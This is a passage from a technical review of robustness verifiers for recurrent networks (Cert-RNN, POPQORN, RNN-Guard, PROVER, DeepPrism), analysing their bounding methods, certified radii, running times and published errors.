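For each network, Du and colleagues certified 1,000 correctly classified test inputs, with one frame perturbed at a time. They repeated each experiment five times and report averages. (In a preliminary test with all frames perturbed, the average for RNN-2-32 fell from 0.0157 to 0.0126.)

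### The search for a radius

Du and colleagues' bisection makes 12 tests per frame, starting at ε = 0.5.

Suppose the correct class scores 1 + 5εe and its rival 0.4 + 3εe, with the same error term e. Cert-RNN's check requires the lowest correct score to be at least the highest rival score, so 1 − 5ε must be at least 0.4 + 3ε. This holds up to ε = 0.075. The search tests 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which fail, then 0.0625, which passes, and narrows the range from there. Its last test, at 0.07495, passes. The printed algorithm then adds one more step, 0.00012, and returns 0.07507 without testing it.

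This value is slightly above the largest radius that the check can prove. The error is at most 0.00012, but an input for which every test fails gets a radius of 0.00012 instead of zero. The program seems to have the same flaw. The radii that Du and colleagues report for single words are all odd multiples of 1/4096, up to rounding, which fits a search that makes 11 tests and returns an untested midpoint. Returning the last value that passed would fix the flaw.

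Bounding the two scores separately reduces the certified radius far more in this example. The margin between them is 0.6 + 2εe, which stays positive up to ε = 0.3, so bounding the margin directly lets the same zonotope certify a radius four times as large. POPQORN's published check also compares separate bounds for each class.

### Certified radii

| Network | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | Ratio | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
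|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-2-32 | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 1.87 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| RNN-7-32 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 1.37 | 0.64 | 4.01 |
| RNN-14-32 | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 13.44 |
| LSTM-1-32 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 1.23 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM-2-32 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 1.20 | 150.00 | 8.42 |
| LSTM-4-32 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 1.02 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| LSTM-7-32 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1.04 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |
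| Film reviews, RNN | 0.0091 | 0.0207 | 2.27 | 1,342.20 | 40.20 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | none | 0.0080 | – | – | 2,464.20 |
| Toxic comments, RNN | 0.0190 | 0.0332 | 1.75 | 2,070.60 | 98.40 |
| Toxic comments, LSTM | none | 0.0117 | – | – | 3,903.60 |
| Web addresses, RNN | 0.0282 | 0.0361 | 1.28 | 2,923.80 | 243.60 |
| Web addresses, LSTM | none | 0.0097 | – | – | 9,851.40 |

POPQORN has no results for the text LSTMs because it needed more than 24 hours for a single word.

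Cert-RNN improves substantially on POPQORN for vanilla RNNs. At ε = 0.01, it proves about 75% of the inputs to RNN-2-32 robust, compared with 25% for POPQORN. On LSTMs, its certified radii are about 20% larger than POPQORN's with one or two frames and almost the same with four or seven. The average radii for LSTM-4-32 differ by 0.0002, which is about the resolution of the search, while the radii of individual inputs have a standard deviation of 0.0045.

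Du and colleagues tested the differences for statistical significance only on the digit RNNs. Those tests seem to have used far fewer than 1,000 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a gap as wide as the one for RNN-2-32 would give a p-value much smaller than the reported 7 × 10⁻⁹.

The Cert-RNN paper also expresses the gain on RNN-2-32 as a ratio of volumes, 1.86³⁹². Raising a ratio to the power of the number of coordinates makes even a small gain look large. The frames of LSTM-4-32 have 196 coordinates, so its 2% gain becomes a factor of about 65 by this measure.

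Certified radii can differ more between separately trained networks than between verifiers. For a seven-frame vanilla RNN with 32 units, Ko and colleagues report an average POPQORN radius of 0.0131 with every frame perturbed. Du and colleagues get 0.0027 from POPQORN for their own network of the same shape, although they perturb only one frame, which should make the radius larger. I would therefore put little weight on Du and colleagues' conclusion that smaller LSTMs are more robust, whereas Ko and colleagues found that radii generally increase with the number of hidden units.

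Ko and colleagues found that successful attacks were thirteen times as large as the certified radii on their four-frame RNN, and about 32 times as large on a 14-frame LSTM with 32 units (0.3148 against 0.0099). Du and colleagues report no attacks on their networks, so their experiment doesn't measure how much of such a gap Cert-RNN closes.

### How POPQORN computes its bounds

POPQORN also encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines or planes, but it works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on a class score in a vanilla RNN, it proceeds as follows:

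1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden units.
2. Replace each unit that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight by its lower line. The score's bound is now a weighted sum of pre-activations.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its own weighted sum of the previous hidden state and the current frame, and add up the coefficients of each variable.
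4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the first frame. Only the input coordinates and a constant remain.
5. Evaluate this expression at the unperturbed input, and add ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of the perturbed coordinates.

The lower bound swaps the two lines in step 2. This procedure, called backsubstitution, needs an interval for every pre-activation to choose the lines, and it finds each interval by running the same procedure from that pre-activation.

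In an LSTM, POPQORN replaces each product with a plane. The plane for σ(p_o) tanh(c(t)) transfers the weight to p_o and c(t). The planes for the other two products then transfer the weight on c(t) to p_f, p_i, p_g and c(t−1). Ko and colleagues have no formula for the planes, so they find each one by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent, adjusting the plane's coefficients in small steps.

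### Does correlation explain the difference?

Du and colleagues attribute Cert-RNN's larger radii mainly to its tracking of correlations between variables. They write that POPQORN relies on interval arithmetic, which doesn't record these correlations. This misdescribes POPQORN's backsubstitution. Step 3 adds up all the coefficients of a variable before step 5 takes absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

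The two-unit tanh network shows this. At step 3 its pre-activation is 0.6(u − v), where u and v are the tanh of the same number p, which lies between −0.12 and 0.12. With the chord rule's lines, the upper bound is

0.6(ap + C2) − 0.6(ap + C1) = 0.6(C2 − C1) = 0.00026.

The terms in p cancel, and the result is the same as the zonotope's. A box gives 0.143. In general, if backsubstitution uses the same parallel lines as a zonotope, it gives the same bounds, because the slopes don't depend on which line step 2 selects.

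A weaker version of the explanation could still hold, because POPQORN's upper and lower lines may have different slopes, in which case the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose p lies in [−4, 0], and the verifier uses the chord as the upper line and the tangent at −2 as the lower line. These lines are 0.46 apart on average, closer than the chord rule's parallel lines, which are 0.54 apart. But they give an upper bound of 0.82 on u − v, compared with 0.54 for the parallel lines.

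The coarse version of Cert-RNN provides a better test. Cert-RNN-Pre is also a zonotope method and keeps the same shared error terms, but it uses the coarse product rule. If correlation were the main reason for Cert-RNN's lead, Cert-RNN-Pre should beat POPQORN too. Instead, it has a smaller average radius on all nine LSTMs. The four with 32 units are typical:

| Network | Coarse rule | POPQORN | Direct rule | Coarse minutes | Direct minutes |
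|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-1-32 | 0.0132 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 0.90 | 2.66 |
| LSTM-2-32 | 0.0132 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 2.47 | 8.42 |
| LSTM-4-32 | 0.0071 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 7.61 | 29.24 |
| LSTM-7-32 | 0.0031 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 20.82 | 90.99 |

How closely the planes fit the products therefore seems to matter more than the choice between a zonotope and backsubstitution. The direct rule's radius is 42% larger than the coarse rule's with one frame and 81% larger with seven, so a poor fit appears to reduce the radius more when the errors pass through more steps. The direct rule takes three to five times as long. Lin and colleagues also attribute Cert-RNN's improvement over POPQORN to its tighter enclosures of the activation functions and products, and don't mention correlation.

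It is less clear why the direct rule loses its lead over POPQORN on longer sequences. One possible cause is that the rule sets the gate slope to zero when the tanh's argument or the old cell state can take either sign, whereas POPQORN can tilt its planes in every case. Bounds on the cell state tend to widen from step to step, so uncertain signs probably become more common.

The published table contains an unsound upper plane, which makes the small LSTM gains harder to trust. If the program uses the same formula, some of Cert-RNN's LSTM radii are too large, and this error could easily account for a lead of 2% or 4%.

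### The missing box baseline

Neither verifier in this experiment is a box verifier, so the results don't measure what zonotopes gain over boxes. Du and colleagues could easily have added a box verifier by setting all the slopes in their rules to zero.

Ko and colleagues compared their planes with constant bounds on LSTMs in a supplement. The constant bounds are close to a box baseline, but the comparison doesn't include zonotopes.

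*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) provides a cleaner comparison, but for neural ODEs, in which a network defines a differential equation and a solver follows it in small steps. The paper tests one verifier on images of clothing with boxes alone, with linear bounds alone, and with both. Linear bounds give a higher certified accuracy than boxes, and the combination gives the highest in every setting. Errors from one step enter the next in a neural ODE, as they do in a recurrent network, so boxes would probably also do worse on Du and colleagues' networks, but the result is little help in estimating by how much.

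### Running times

The times in the table must cover many inputs, presumably all 1,000. If POPQORN took 1,523 minutes for each input to LSTM-7-32, 1,000 inputs would take almost three years. If the times are totals for 1,000 inputs, POPQORN averages about 91 seconds per input and Cert-RNN about 5.5.

POPQORN's use of gradient descent probably explains the difference on LSTMs. Perturbing each of seven frames in turn, with 12 values of ε per frame, requires about 59,000 planes for one input to LSTM-7-32. POPQORN fits each plane iteratively, while Cert-RNN computes its planes from formulas, with at most a short search for a point of tangency.

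Du and colleagues write that POPQORN's time increases sharply on larger LSTMs while Cert-RNN remains efficient. Their measurements show the same growth for both. From one frame to seven, POPQORN's time rises by a factor of 33 and Cert-RNN's by a factor of 34. Cert-RNN is between 11 and 21 times faster on all nine digit LSTMs, with no clear trend. (The paper also gives a speedup of 23 for LSTM-1-32, but the times in its table give 17.6.)

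On the digit RNNs, which need only lines, not planes, POPQORN is four to nine times faster than Cert-RNN. Du and colleagues explain that POPQORN's code runs in parallel and theirs does not. The measured times therefore depend as much on the implementations as on the methods. With the vanilla RNN, Cert-RNN takes about 15 seconds to do 9.2 billion multiplications per web address, or roughly 600 million a second. That is a small fraction of what a graphics card can do, so a parallel version could probably be much faster.

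The text RNNs don't fit this pattern, since POPQORN is 33 times slower than Cert-RNN on film reviews even though these RNNs need no planes either. POPQORN's running time rises from 1.4 minutes for 14-frame digits to 1,342 minutes for reviews of about 22 words, far more than the extra length would explain. Perhaps its code processes many digits at once but must handle reviews one by one because their lengths differ.

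Cert-RNN's advantage on text also shrinks as the sequences get longer, from a factor of 33 on reviews to 21 on comments and 12 on web addresses. The tasks differ in other ways, but a zonotope that gains error terms at every step and never drops any would produce this trend. On the LSTM for web addresses, Cert-RNN takes almost seven days to process the whole set, or about ten minutes per address.

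### Sensitive words

The search finds a separate radius for each frame, so it also gives a ranking of the words in a sentence. Ko and colleagues call a word sensitive if its certified radius is small, which means the verifier can certify the classification only for small changes to the word's embedding. The three words with the smallest radii include "name" in a question that their LSTM classifies as asking about an entity, and "mountain" in one that it classifies as asking about a location.

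Du and colleagues apply the idea to toxic comments. They have no labels for which words should be sensitive, so they inspect the results by hand and print five comments that the LSTM correctly classes as toxic. The word with the smallest radius is "stupid" in one comment (0.0178), "idiot" in two (0.0149 and 0.0071) and "hypocrisy" in another (0.0085). In the fifth, "loser" and "mental" tie at 0.0081. They find no such telling words in normal comments.

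The rest of the ranking is less convincing. In the comment where "idiot" has a radius of 0.0071, a comma has the next smallest. In the comment with "stupid", the words "this" and "idea" have a radius of 0.0183, only one search step larger than that of "stupid", while "junk" has a radius of 0.0334, larger than that of "a".

A word's position seems to have a strong effect on its radius. In all five comments the last word has a larger radius than the first, and in the "stupid" comment the radii rise from 0.0183 to 0.0564. Ko and colleagues find that later points in pen strokes also tend to have larger radii. Their explanation is that each point records a movement from the one before, so changing an early point shifts the rest of the drawing.

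That explanation doesn't apply to words, but looser bounds could produce the same pattern in both cases. A perturbation of the first word passes through every later LSTM step, and each step adds error, while a perturbation of the last word passes through only one step. An early word can therefore have a small certified radius even if the network hardly depends on it. Attacking each word separately would give upper bounds on the same radii and show whether the early words really are more sensitive.

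## RNN-Guard: perturbing every frame at once

Cert-RNN's radii in the comparison with POPQORN hold only if the attacker changes a single frame. RNN-Guard, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, certifies a network against an attacker who changes every frame. This larger set of inputs loosens the zonotope bounds, and RNN-Guard recovers some of the tightness by keeping a box alongside the zonotope.

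### From one frame to all frames

The one-frame set of inputs is a proper subset of the all-frame set. The all-frame set contains every one-frame sequence because each frame may keep its original value. It also contains sequences in which two or more frames have changed, which a one-frame attacker cannot produce.

If the network reads two frames of one number each, perturbing both frames at once gives a square of possible inputs. Perturbing only one frame at a time gives a cross through the square's centre, so a verifier that certifies each frame separately does not check the rest of the square.

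The two radii have a simple relation if the margin is linear in the perturbations. Suppose the margin starts at m and each unit of perturbation in frame t can lower it by s_t. The radius for frame t alone is then r_t = m/s_t, and the all-frame radius is

m/(s_1 + … + s_T) = 1/(1/r_1 + … + 1/r_T).

With fourteen equally sensitive frames, it is a fourteenth of the one-frame radius.

No such rule holds for nonlinear networks. Suppose the margin is 1 − 100 d1 d2, where d1 and d2 are the shifts in two frames. Changing only one frame leaves the margin at 1, but shifting both by slightly more than 0.1 makes it negative. An LSTM can produce terms like this because it multiplies gates that depend on the current frame by a cell state that depends on earlier ones.

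### Why the bounds become looser

When every frame can change, each step adds the current frame's uncertainty to the uncertainty already in the hidden state. For example, if a hidden unit reads word embeddings of 50 coordinates with input weights that average 0.1 in absolute value, then at ε = 0.03 every word adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.15 to the radius of the pre-activation. If only one frame is perturbed, the 0.15 is added only once.

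A straight line fits a long piece of the tanh curve less well than a short one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the intervals [0, 1] and [0, 2], where the chord rule has new errors of 0.041 and 0.141 respectively, so doubling the width makes the error about three and a half times as large.

The range also becomes too wide. If the pre-activation is 1 + e₁, with range [0, 2], the chord rule gives

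tanh(1 + e₁) = 0.6233 + 0.4820e₁ + 0.1413e₂,

with range [0, 1.247]. The true range is [0, 0.964], and a tanh can never exceed 1. The next weighted sum still has to allow for the impossible values.

### How InterZono works

InterZono, the enclosure in RNN-Guard, consists of a main zonotope and a support, which is a box after every activation. The main zonotope keeps the shared error terms, and the support keeps a tighter range for each variable. A vanilla RNN step works as follows:

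1. Apply the weighted sum to the main zonotope and to the support.
2. Compute an interval for each pre-activation from both, and keep the higher of the two lower ends and the lower of the two upper ends.
3. Fit the chord rule's parallel lines to this interval, and pass the main zonotope through them.
4. Apply tanh to the two ends of the interval. The results are the ends of the new support box.

The published formula for step 4 leaves out the tanh and uses the ends of the pre-activation interval directly, so it is unsound as written. In Du and colleagues' example network, one pre-activation ranges over [1, 5], and the chord rule gives [0.762, 1.143] for its tanh. The published formula would make the support [1, 5], so the combined interval would be [1, 1.143], which contains none of the values that tanh produces. This looks like a slip in the write-up, because the paper's proofs assume the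 correct box and its formula for the product of a sigmoid and a tanh applies both functions.

For the pre-activation 1 + e₁, the hidden unit's correct support is [0, 0.964]. If the next pre-activation is this hidden unit with weight 1, a plain zonotope verifier fits its lines over [0, 1.247], whereas InterZono fits them over [0, 0.964].

| | After the first tanh | After the second tanh |
|---|---|---|
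| True range | [0, 0.964] | [0, 0.746] |
| Plain zonotope: new error | 0.141 | 0.065 |
| Plain zonotope: range | [0, 1.247] | [0, 0.977] |
| InterZono: new error | 0.141 | 0.038 |
| InterZono: range of the main zonotope | [0, 1.247] | [0, 1.040] |
| InterZono: support | [0, 0.964] | [0, 0.746] |

InterZono does not improve the main zonotope at the first tanh, because the support hasn't yet narrowed the interval. At the second tanh, InterZono cuts the new error by about 40%, and the support gives the exact range.

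In an LSTM, the support can also determine the sign of a cell state, as the box did in the earlier one-unit example. InterZono chooses its planes from the tighter interval, so it can keep the output gate's slope when the sign is known.

The combination itself has a precedent in program analysis, where Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot paired zonotopes with boxes and other enclosures in 2010.

### What the theorems cover

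Zhang and colleagues prove that InterZono's output after a tanh is tighter than the zonotope's. The new main zonotope and the new support both contain all the true values, so their intersection does too, and the intersection can't be larger than either of them.

The proof refers to the image of the whole main zonotope, which is slightly too broad. In the example, the main zonotope extends to 1.247, but the second pair of lines bounds tanh only up to 0.964. The lines don't have to bound the curve beyond 0.964, because the network never produces those values. InterZono is therefore sound for the states that lie in both enclosures, which include every reachable state.

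The theorem covers one activation. It doesn't prove that InterZono gives a tighter margin than a plain zonotope at the end of a network, and sometimes it gives a looser one. After the second tanh in the table, the main zonotope reaches 1.040, compared with 0.977 for the plain zonotope, because the chord over the shorter interval is steeper and keeps more of the old error terms. Call this hidden unit h, and suppose two other units, v and w, both equal the tanh of the same number between −0.3 and 0.3. Let the margin be

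1.01 − h + v − w.

In both the plain zonotope and InterZono's main zonotope, v and w cancel except for new errors that total 0.007. The plain zonotope's lower bound on the margin is 0.026, so it certifies the input. InterZono's main zonotope gives a lower bound of −0.037. InterZono's support has the exact range for h but can't cancel v against w, and gives −0.319. Neither of InterZono's bounds is positive, so it fails to certify the input.

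The loss occurs because InterZono bounds the margin over each of its two enclosures separately and keeps the better result, rather than bounding it over their intersection. Over the intersection, the support limits h to 0.746 while the main zonotope cancels v and w, and the smallest margin is 0.257. Finding that minimum in general requires a linear program. A remedy that needs less computation is to run the plain zonotope as well and accept a certificate from either verifier.

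A separate theorem states that InterZono has the same time complexity as a zonotope. This is plausible, since bounding the support requires only box arithmetic, while propagating the main zonotope requires multiplying W_h by hundreds or thousands of generators. The running times can still differ by a constant factor.

### Certified accuracy on reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested LSTMs and GRUs with 32 and 64 hidden units that classify reviews as positive or negative. The test sets contain about 4,800 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and about 38,000 Yelp reviews. The attacker can change all the words in a review. The baseline is RNN-Guard with a plain zonotope, so the comparison isolates the effect of the support.

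| Reviews | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, zonotope | Certified, InterZono | Seconds, zonotope | Seconds, InterZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | LSTM-32 | 73.78% | 6.80% | 14.81% | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| Film | LSTM-64 | 73.63% | 5.79% | 10.58% | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Film | GRU-32 | 73.49% | 17.38% | 17.83% | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Film | GRU-64 | 74.71% | 17.14% | 18.18% | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Yelp | LSTM-32 | 72.39% | 15.67% | 27.37% | 910 | 1,100 |
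| Yelp | LSTM-64 | 73.16% | 14.32% | 22.60% | 980 | 1,100 |
| Yelp | GRU-32 | 71.34% | 21.69% | 22.07% | 450 | 530 |
| Yelp | GRU-64 | 73.14% | 28.81% | 29.44% | 540 | 640 |

The support more than doubles the certified accuracy of LSTM-32 on film reviews and raises it by 11.7 percentage points on Yelp. It adds at most about one point for the GRUs.

The paper's explanation is that LSTMs have more variables and more nonlinear functions, and that InterZono's advantage comes from bounding those functions. This doesn't fit all the results, because LSTM-64 has twice as many hidden units as LSTM-32 but gains less on both sets of reviews.

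The last operation in each cell may matter more, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation. An LSTM's hidden state is a sigmoid times a tanh, so its support stays between −1 and 1. A GRU instead adds two products, (1 − z) ⊙ n and z ⊙ h, and a box doesn't capture the fact that the two gates sum to 1. Suppose n and h both lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and z lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The new hidden state must stay within [−0.5, 0.5], but the box for each product is [−0.4, 0.4], and their sum is [−0.8, 0.8]. The support therefore widens from step to step and contributes less.

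The paper's table omits ε. The four Yelp accuracies are identical to those the paper gives for networks trained with RNN-Guard, so these are probably the same networks. If so, ε must have been above 0.03, because at that radius the paper reports a certified accuracy of 66.39% for the trained LSTM-32. The gain from the support could differ on networks trained normally.

The film-review times are poor evidence that the support adds no running time. All eight lie within about one second of each other, although on Yelp the LSTMs take about twice as long as the GRUs. Each time in seconds is also within 0.3 of the network's accuracy in per cent, which suggests a copying error. On Yelp, InterZono takes 12% to 21% longer, a small increase given the gain on LSTMs.

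Like the comparison between Cert-RNN and POPQORN, the experiments don't include a run with a box alone. The results therefore measure what a box adds to a zonotope, but not how much better the combination is than a box alone.

### Earlier all-frame certificates

Zhang and colleagues describe RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against attacks on several frames. Several earlier papers had already published such certificates.

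POPQORN's tests on MNIST let every frame vary. Ko and colleagues reported average radii for these tests in 2019, including 0.0202 for a four-frame LSTM with 32 hidden units and 0.0165 for a seven-frame one. Du and colleagues are therefore also mistaken when they write that POPQORN can't handle this kind of attack.

In the same year, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* bounded the outputs of LSTMs when an attacker can replace every word with a similar one. The median film review in its data has 10³¹ possible variants. The method encloses the embeddings of each word's permitted substitutes in the smallest possible box, then propagates the boxes through the network. Zhang and colleagues call extending abstract domains to discrete word changes an open challenge, but a zonotope verifier could start from the same boxes, with one error term for each coordinate.

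The speech perturbations that Ryou and colleagues certified against in 2020 also affect every frame. In the same paper, they certified digit classifiers with all frames perturbed by up to 0.01, and called this a more natural assumption than perturbing only one frame.

The closest precedent is Cert-RNN, which uses zonotopes too. Du and colleagues published preliminary all-frame radii for eight vanilla RNNs on digits in 2021. Two of the rows look misprinted. The one for RNN-4-32 has the same number, 0.0044, as the mean, the standard deviation and the running time. For RNN-7-32 the all-frame mean is larger than the one-frame mean, which shouldn't happen for the same network and inputs. The other six are plausible:

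| Network | One frame | All frames | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-2-32 | 0.0157 | 0.0126 | 0.80 |
| RNN-2-64 | 0.0152 | 0.0130 | 0.86 |
| RNN-4-64 | 0.0056 | 0.0047 | 0.84 |
| RNN-7-64 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 | 0.94 |
| RNN-14-32 | 0.0270 | 0.0127 | 0.47 |
| RNN-14-64 | 0.0166 | 0.0074 | 0.45 |

By the linear rule, a network with fourteen equally sensitive frames would keep only 7% of its one-frame radius, but these two networks keep almost half. The one-frame radius is already the smallest over all frames, so a few sensitive frames probably account for most of the risk. A film review may behave differently because it has more frames and its meaning can depend on many of them.

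All-frame certification also takes less time, because it needs one search for ε instead of one per frame. For RNN-14-32, the reported time falls from 13.4 minutes to 32 seconds, a factor of 25. Running one search instead of fourteen would account for a factor of only about 14, so the preliminary test may have used fewer inputs.

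## PROVER and DeepPrism: bounds whose two planes need not be parallel

Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard enclose every gate product between two parallel planes, because a zonotope can give a variable only one slope. The main rival method, DeepPoly, gives each variable a lower and an upper bound with separate slopes. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced it for feedforward networks in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), and Ryou and colleagues extended it to LSTMs in their verifier PROVER. DeepPrism, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2025, changes how PROVER chooses its planes.

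### Two slopes for one variable

For each variable h, DeepPoly stores an interval and two linear bounds, L ≤ h ≤ U, written in terms of earlier variables. It bounds weighted sums by backsubstitution, as POPQORN does. To find a lower bound on a sum, it replaces each h with L if its weight is positive and with U if its weight is negative.

Giving the two lines different slopes helps when bounding a square, such as y = x² for x between 1 and 5. The closest parallel bounds are 6x − 9 and 6x − 5, but the lower one falls to −3 at x = 1. This is a problem in speech recognition, where the preprocessing squares its values and later takes a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers. PROVER therefore keeps 6x − 5 as the upper line and uses 4x − 4 as the lower one, apart from a tiny safety threshold. This lower line touches the curve at x = 2 and reaches zero at x = 1.

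Suppose a later step needs a lower bound on 5x − y. The weight of y is negative, so backsubstitution uses the upper line:

5x − y ≥ 5x − (6x − 5) = 5 − x ≥ 0.

A lower bound on y itself uses the other line and gives y ≥ 0. No zonotope for y can prove both facts. It keeps y from going negative only if its slope is at most 4, and it proves that 5x − y is never negative only if its slope is at least 5. (A box kept alongside the zonotope, as in InterZono, would solve this particular case.)

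The second slope doesn't directly improve the bound on a single margin. Backsubstitution gives each variable one weight, so it uses only one of the variable's two bounds. A zonotope with the slope of that bound gives the same result if both methods fit their planes over the same intervals. Separate slopes help because a verifier must compute both ends of an interval before it can bound the next tanh, and because it usually has to prove several margins.

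Non-parallel lines can also loosen the bounds. In the earlier example of two hidden units that both equal tanh(p), lines with different slopes gave an upper bound of 0.82 on the difference between the units, compared with 0.54 for parallel lines. DeepPoly is therefore not more precise than zonotopes for every choice of lines, although Ryou and colleagues describe it as more precise for neural networks.

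### What the backward passes cost

Backsubstitution makes a separate backward pass to find the interval of each pre-activation. With n hidden units, T steps and p coordinates in a perturbed first frame, a vanilla RNN needs

n³(T − 1)(T − 2) + 2n²p(T − 1)

multiplications by the weights. For the web-address network with 32 units, 48 steps and 144 coordinates, this is 85 million, compared with 44 million for the zonotope. The count is about twice as high because the lower and upper bounds have separate coefficients.

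The slides for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describe backsubstitution as computationally intensive. They present GPUPoly, a version for graphics cards that is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks.

Once the intervals are known, however, another pass for one margin needs only about 53,000 multiplications in this example, because it starts from a single row of coefficients. A verifier can therefore try many sets of planes for the same margin, whereas propagating a new zonotope forwards would take 44 million multiplications for each set.

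### How PROVER chooses its planes

To find a lower plane for σ(p) tanh(q), PROVER proceeds as follows:

1. Find intervals for p and q by backsubstitution. Together they form a rectangle.
2. Draw 100 random points from the rectangle.
3. Use linear programming to find the plane that lies below the surface at all these points and has the smallest total gap to it.
4. Find the point in the whole rectangle where the plane rises furthest above the surface, and shift the plane down by that amount.

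The upper plane works the same way. Step 3 alone would be unsound, because the surface can dip below the plane between the sampled points. Step 4 corrects this exactly. The largest violation must lie at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge matches the plane's, or at an interior point where both slopes match. For σ(p) tanh(q), solving a fourth-degree equation in σ(p) gives the interior points. For σ(p)c, where c is the old cell state, Ryou and colleagues prove that the largest violation cannot lie at an interior point. Because PROVER also checks the edges, it avoids the mistake in Cert-RNN's published table, which places an upper plane below part of the surface.

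As the number of samples grows, the plane approaches the one with the smallest average gap. But minimizing the gap at every product doesn't guarantee the best margin, so PROVER has a slower version that computes five lower and five upper planes per product. One of each comes from samples across the whole rectangle, and the others come from the four triangles made by cutting it along either diagonal. Every plane is sound over the whole rectangle, so any weighted average of the five lower planes, or of the five upper planes, is sound too if the weights are positive and sum to 1.

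Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin. It runs separately for each rival class, for at most 100 updates, and stops as soon as the bound is positive. POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but it fits each plane without taking the margin into account.

### The one-cell example

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method with one LSTM step, an input x between −1.2 and 1.2, and an old cell state of zero. All the gates of the first hidden unit have pre-activation x, and all those of the second have q = 0.5x + 1. The hidden units are also the class scores:

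c1 = σ(x) tanh(x), h1 = σ(x) tanh(c1)

c2 = σ(q) tanh(q), h2 = σ(q) tanh(c2).

The task is to prove that h2 is always greater than h1. With one plane per bound, PROVER obtains

c2 ≥ 0.34q + 0.09, h2 ≥ 0.04q + 0.46c2 + 0.01

c1 ≤ 0.34x + 0.25, h1 ≤ −0.09x + 0.66c1 + 0.14.

Substituting the cell states and then q gives h2 ≥ 0.098x + 0.248 and h1 ≤ 0.134x + 0.305. The margin is therefore at least −0.036x − 0.057, which is −0.10 at x = 1.2, so the check fails. (The paper prints −0.11. It also gives the range of c2 as [−0.79, 0.62], which must be a misprint, since c2 really lies between 0.23 and 0.77 and the printed planes fit that range.)

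The same cell is small enough to try the other enclosures on it:

| Method | Lower bound on h2 − h1 |
|---|---|
| Box | −0.30 |
| PROVER, one plane per bound | −0.10 |
| Zonotope with Cert-RNN's direct rule | −0.04 |
| PROVER, combined planes | 0.01 |
| True minimum | 0.10 |

The zonotope comes closer to a proof than PROVER's single planes, even though PROVER selected each plane for its small average gap. The coefficients of x in the zonotope's bounds on h2 and h1 are 0.166 and 0.152, which nearly cancel. PROVER's coefficients are 0.098 and 0.134, which cancel less completely.

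The combined planes prove the margin. Sampling from two of the triangles gives a second lower plane for h2, 0.13q + 0.63c2 − 0.17. Gradient descent gives this plane a total weight of 0.69 and the original plane 0.31, so their weighted average is 0.10q + 0.58c2 − 0.11. At x = 1.2, where the true margin is smallest, this raises the lower bound on h2 from 0.43 to 0.49 if c2 has its true value. The actual h2 there is 0.54. Similar changes to the other planes bring the proven margin to 0.01, and the search then stops. The improvement comes from tuning the planes to the margin, which could also help a zonotope with tunable slopes.

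### PROVER's results on images and speech

Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on an LSTM with 32 hidden units that reads MNIST digits in seven frames. They used only ten images because POPQORN was slow. Both versions of PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN for every frame. When the perturbation was in the first frame, the single-plane version took 65 seconds per image, the combined version took 348, and POPQORN took 2,160.

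All three methods gave smaller radii for early frames than for late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to accumulated approximation error. Their explanation supports the suspicion that some early words appeared "sensitive" in the POPQORN and Cert-RNN results because the bounds were loose.

Combining planes matters more when the LSTM has several layers, each reading the hidden states of the one below. With every frame perturbed by up to 0.01, the single-plane version certified 89% of images for a one-layer, four-frame LSTM but only 65% for a three-layer one. The combined version certified 91% for the one-layer LSTM and 95% for the three-layer one. Ryou and colleagues suggest that more layers give the optimiser more planes to adjust.

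The speech tests measure perturbations in decibels relative to the loudest sample of the recording. At −90 dB, each sample can change by up to about 1/31,600 of that peak, and at −70 dB by up to about 1/3,200. One network has two LSTM layers with 32 units each and recognises spoken digits with 83.6% accuracy. The single-plane version of PROVER certified 86% of correctly classified recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. At −70 dB, combining planes roughly doubled the number certified.

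In these tests, Ryou and colleagues also compared linear bounds directly with intervals, but only for the preprocessing. When they replaced the linear bounds on the square and the logarithm with intervals, the certified share fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. They kept the same LSTM verifier, so the loss must come from the preprocessing bounds.

On a harder network that distinguishes 35 spoken words, the combined version certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. It also took longer, since it must rule out 34 other words for each recording.

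### DeepPrism's objective

DeepPrism finds both planes for a gate product in one linear program. The planes and the sides of the rectangle enclose a solid, and Lin and colleagues want its volume and surface area to be small. They minimise

0.674 × height + 0.326 × tilt.

The height is the gap between the planes at the centre of the rectangle, which is the volume divided by the rectangle's area. The tilt is the sum, over both planes, of how far each of the four corners lies above or below the plane's centre, and it is used as a proxy for the surface area. Lin and colleagues found the weight 0.674 by trying values in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one with the highest average margin.

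They argue that PROVER loses precision because it fits the two planes separately, but their joint program has the same solution as two separate ones. This is because, in their formula, the height is the upper plane's centre value minus the lower plane's, the tilt is a sum of one term for each plane, and every constraint involves only one plane.

The height term isn't new either, so the real change is the penalty on tilt. Because a plane's average over a rectangle equals its value at the centre, PROVER's sampling already approximately minimises the height, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

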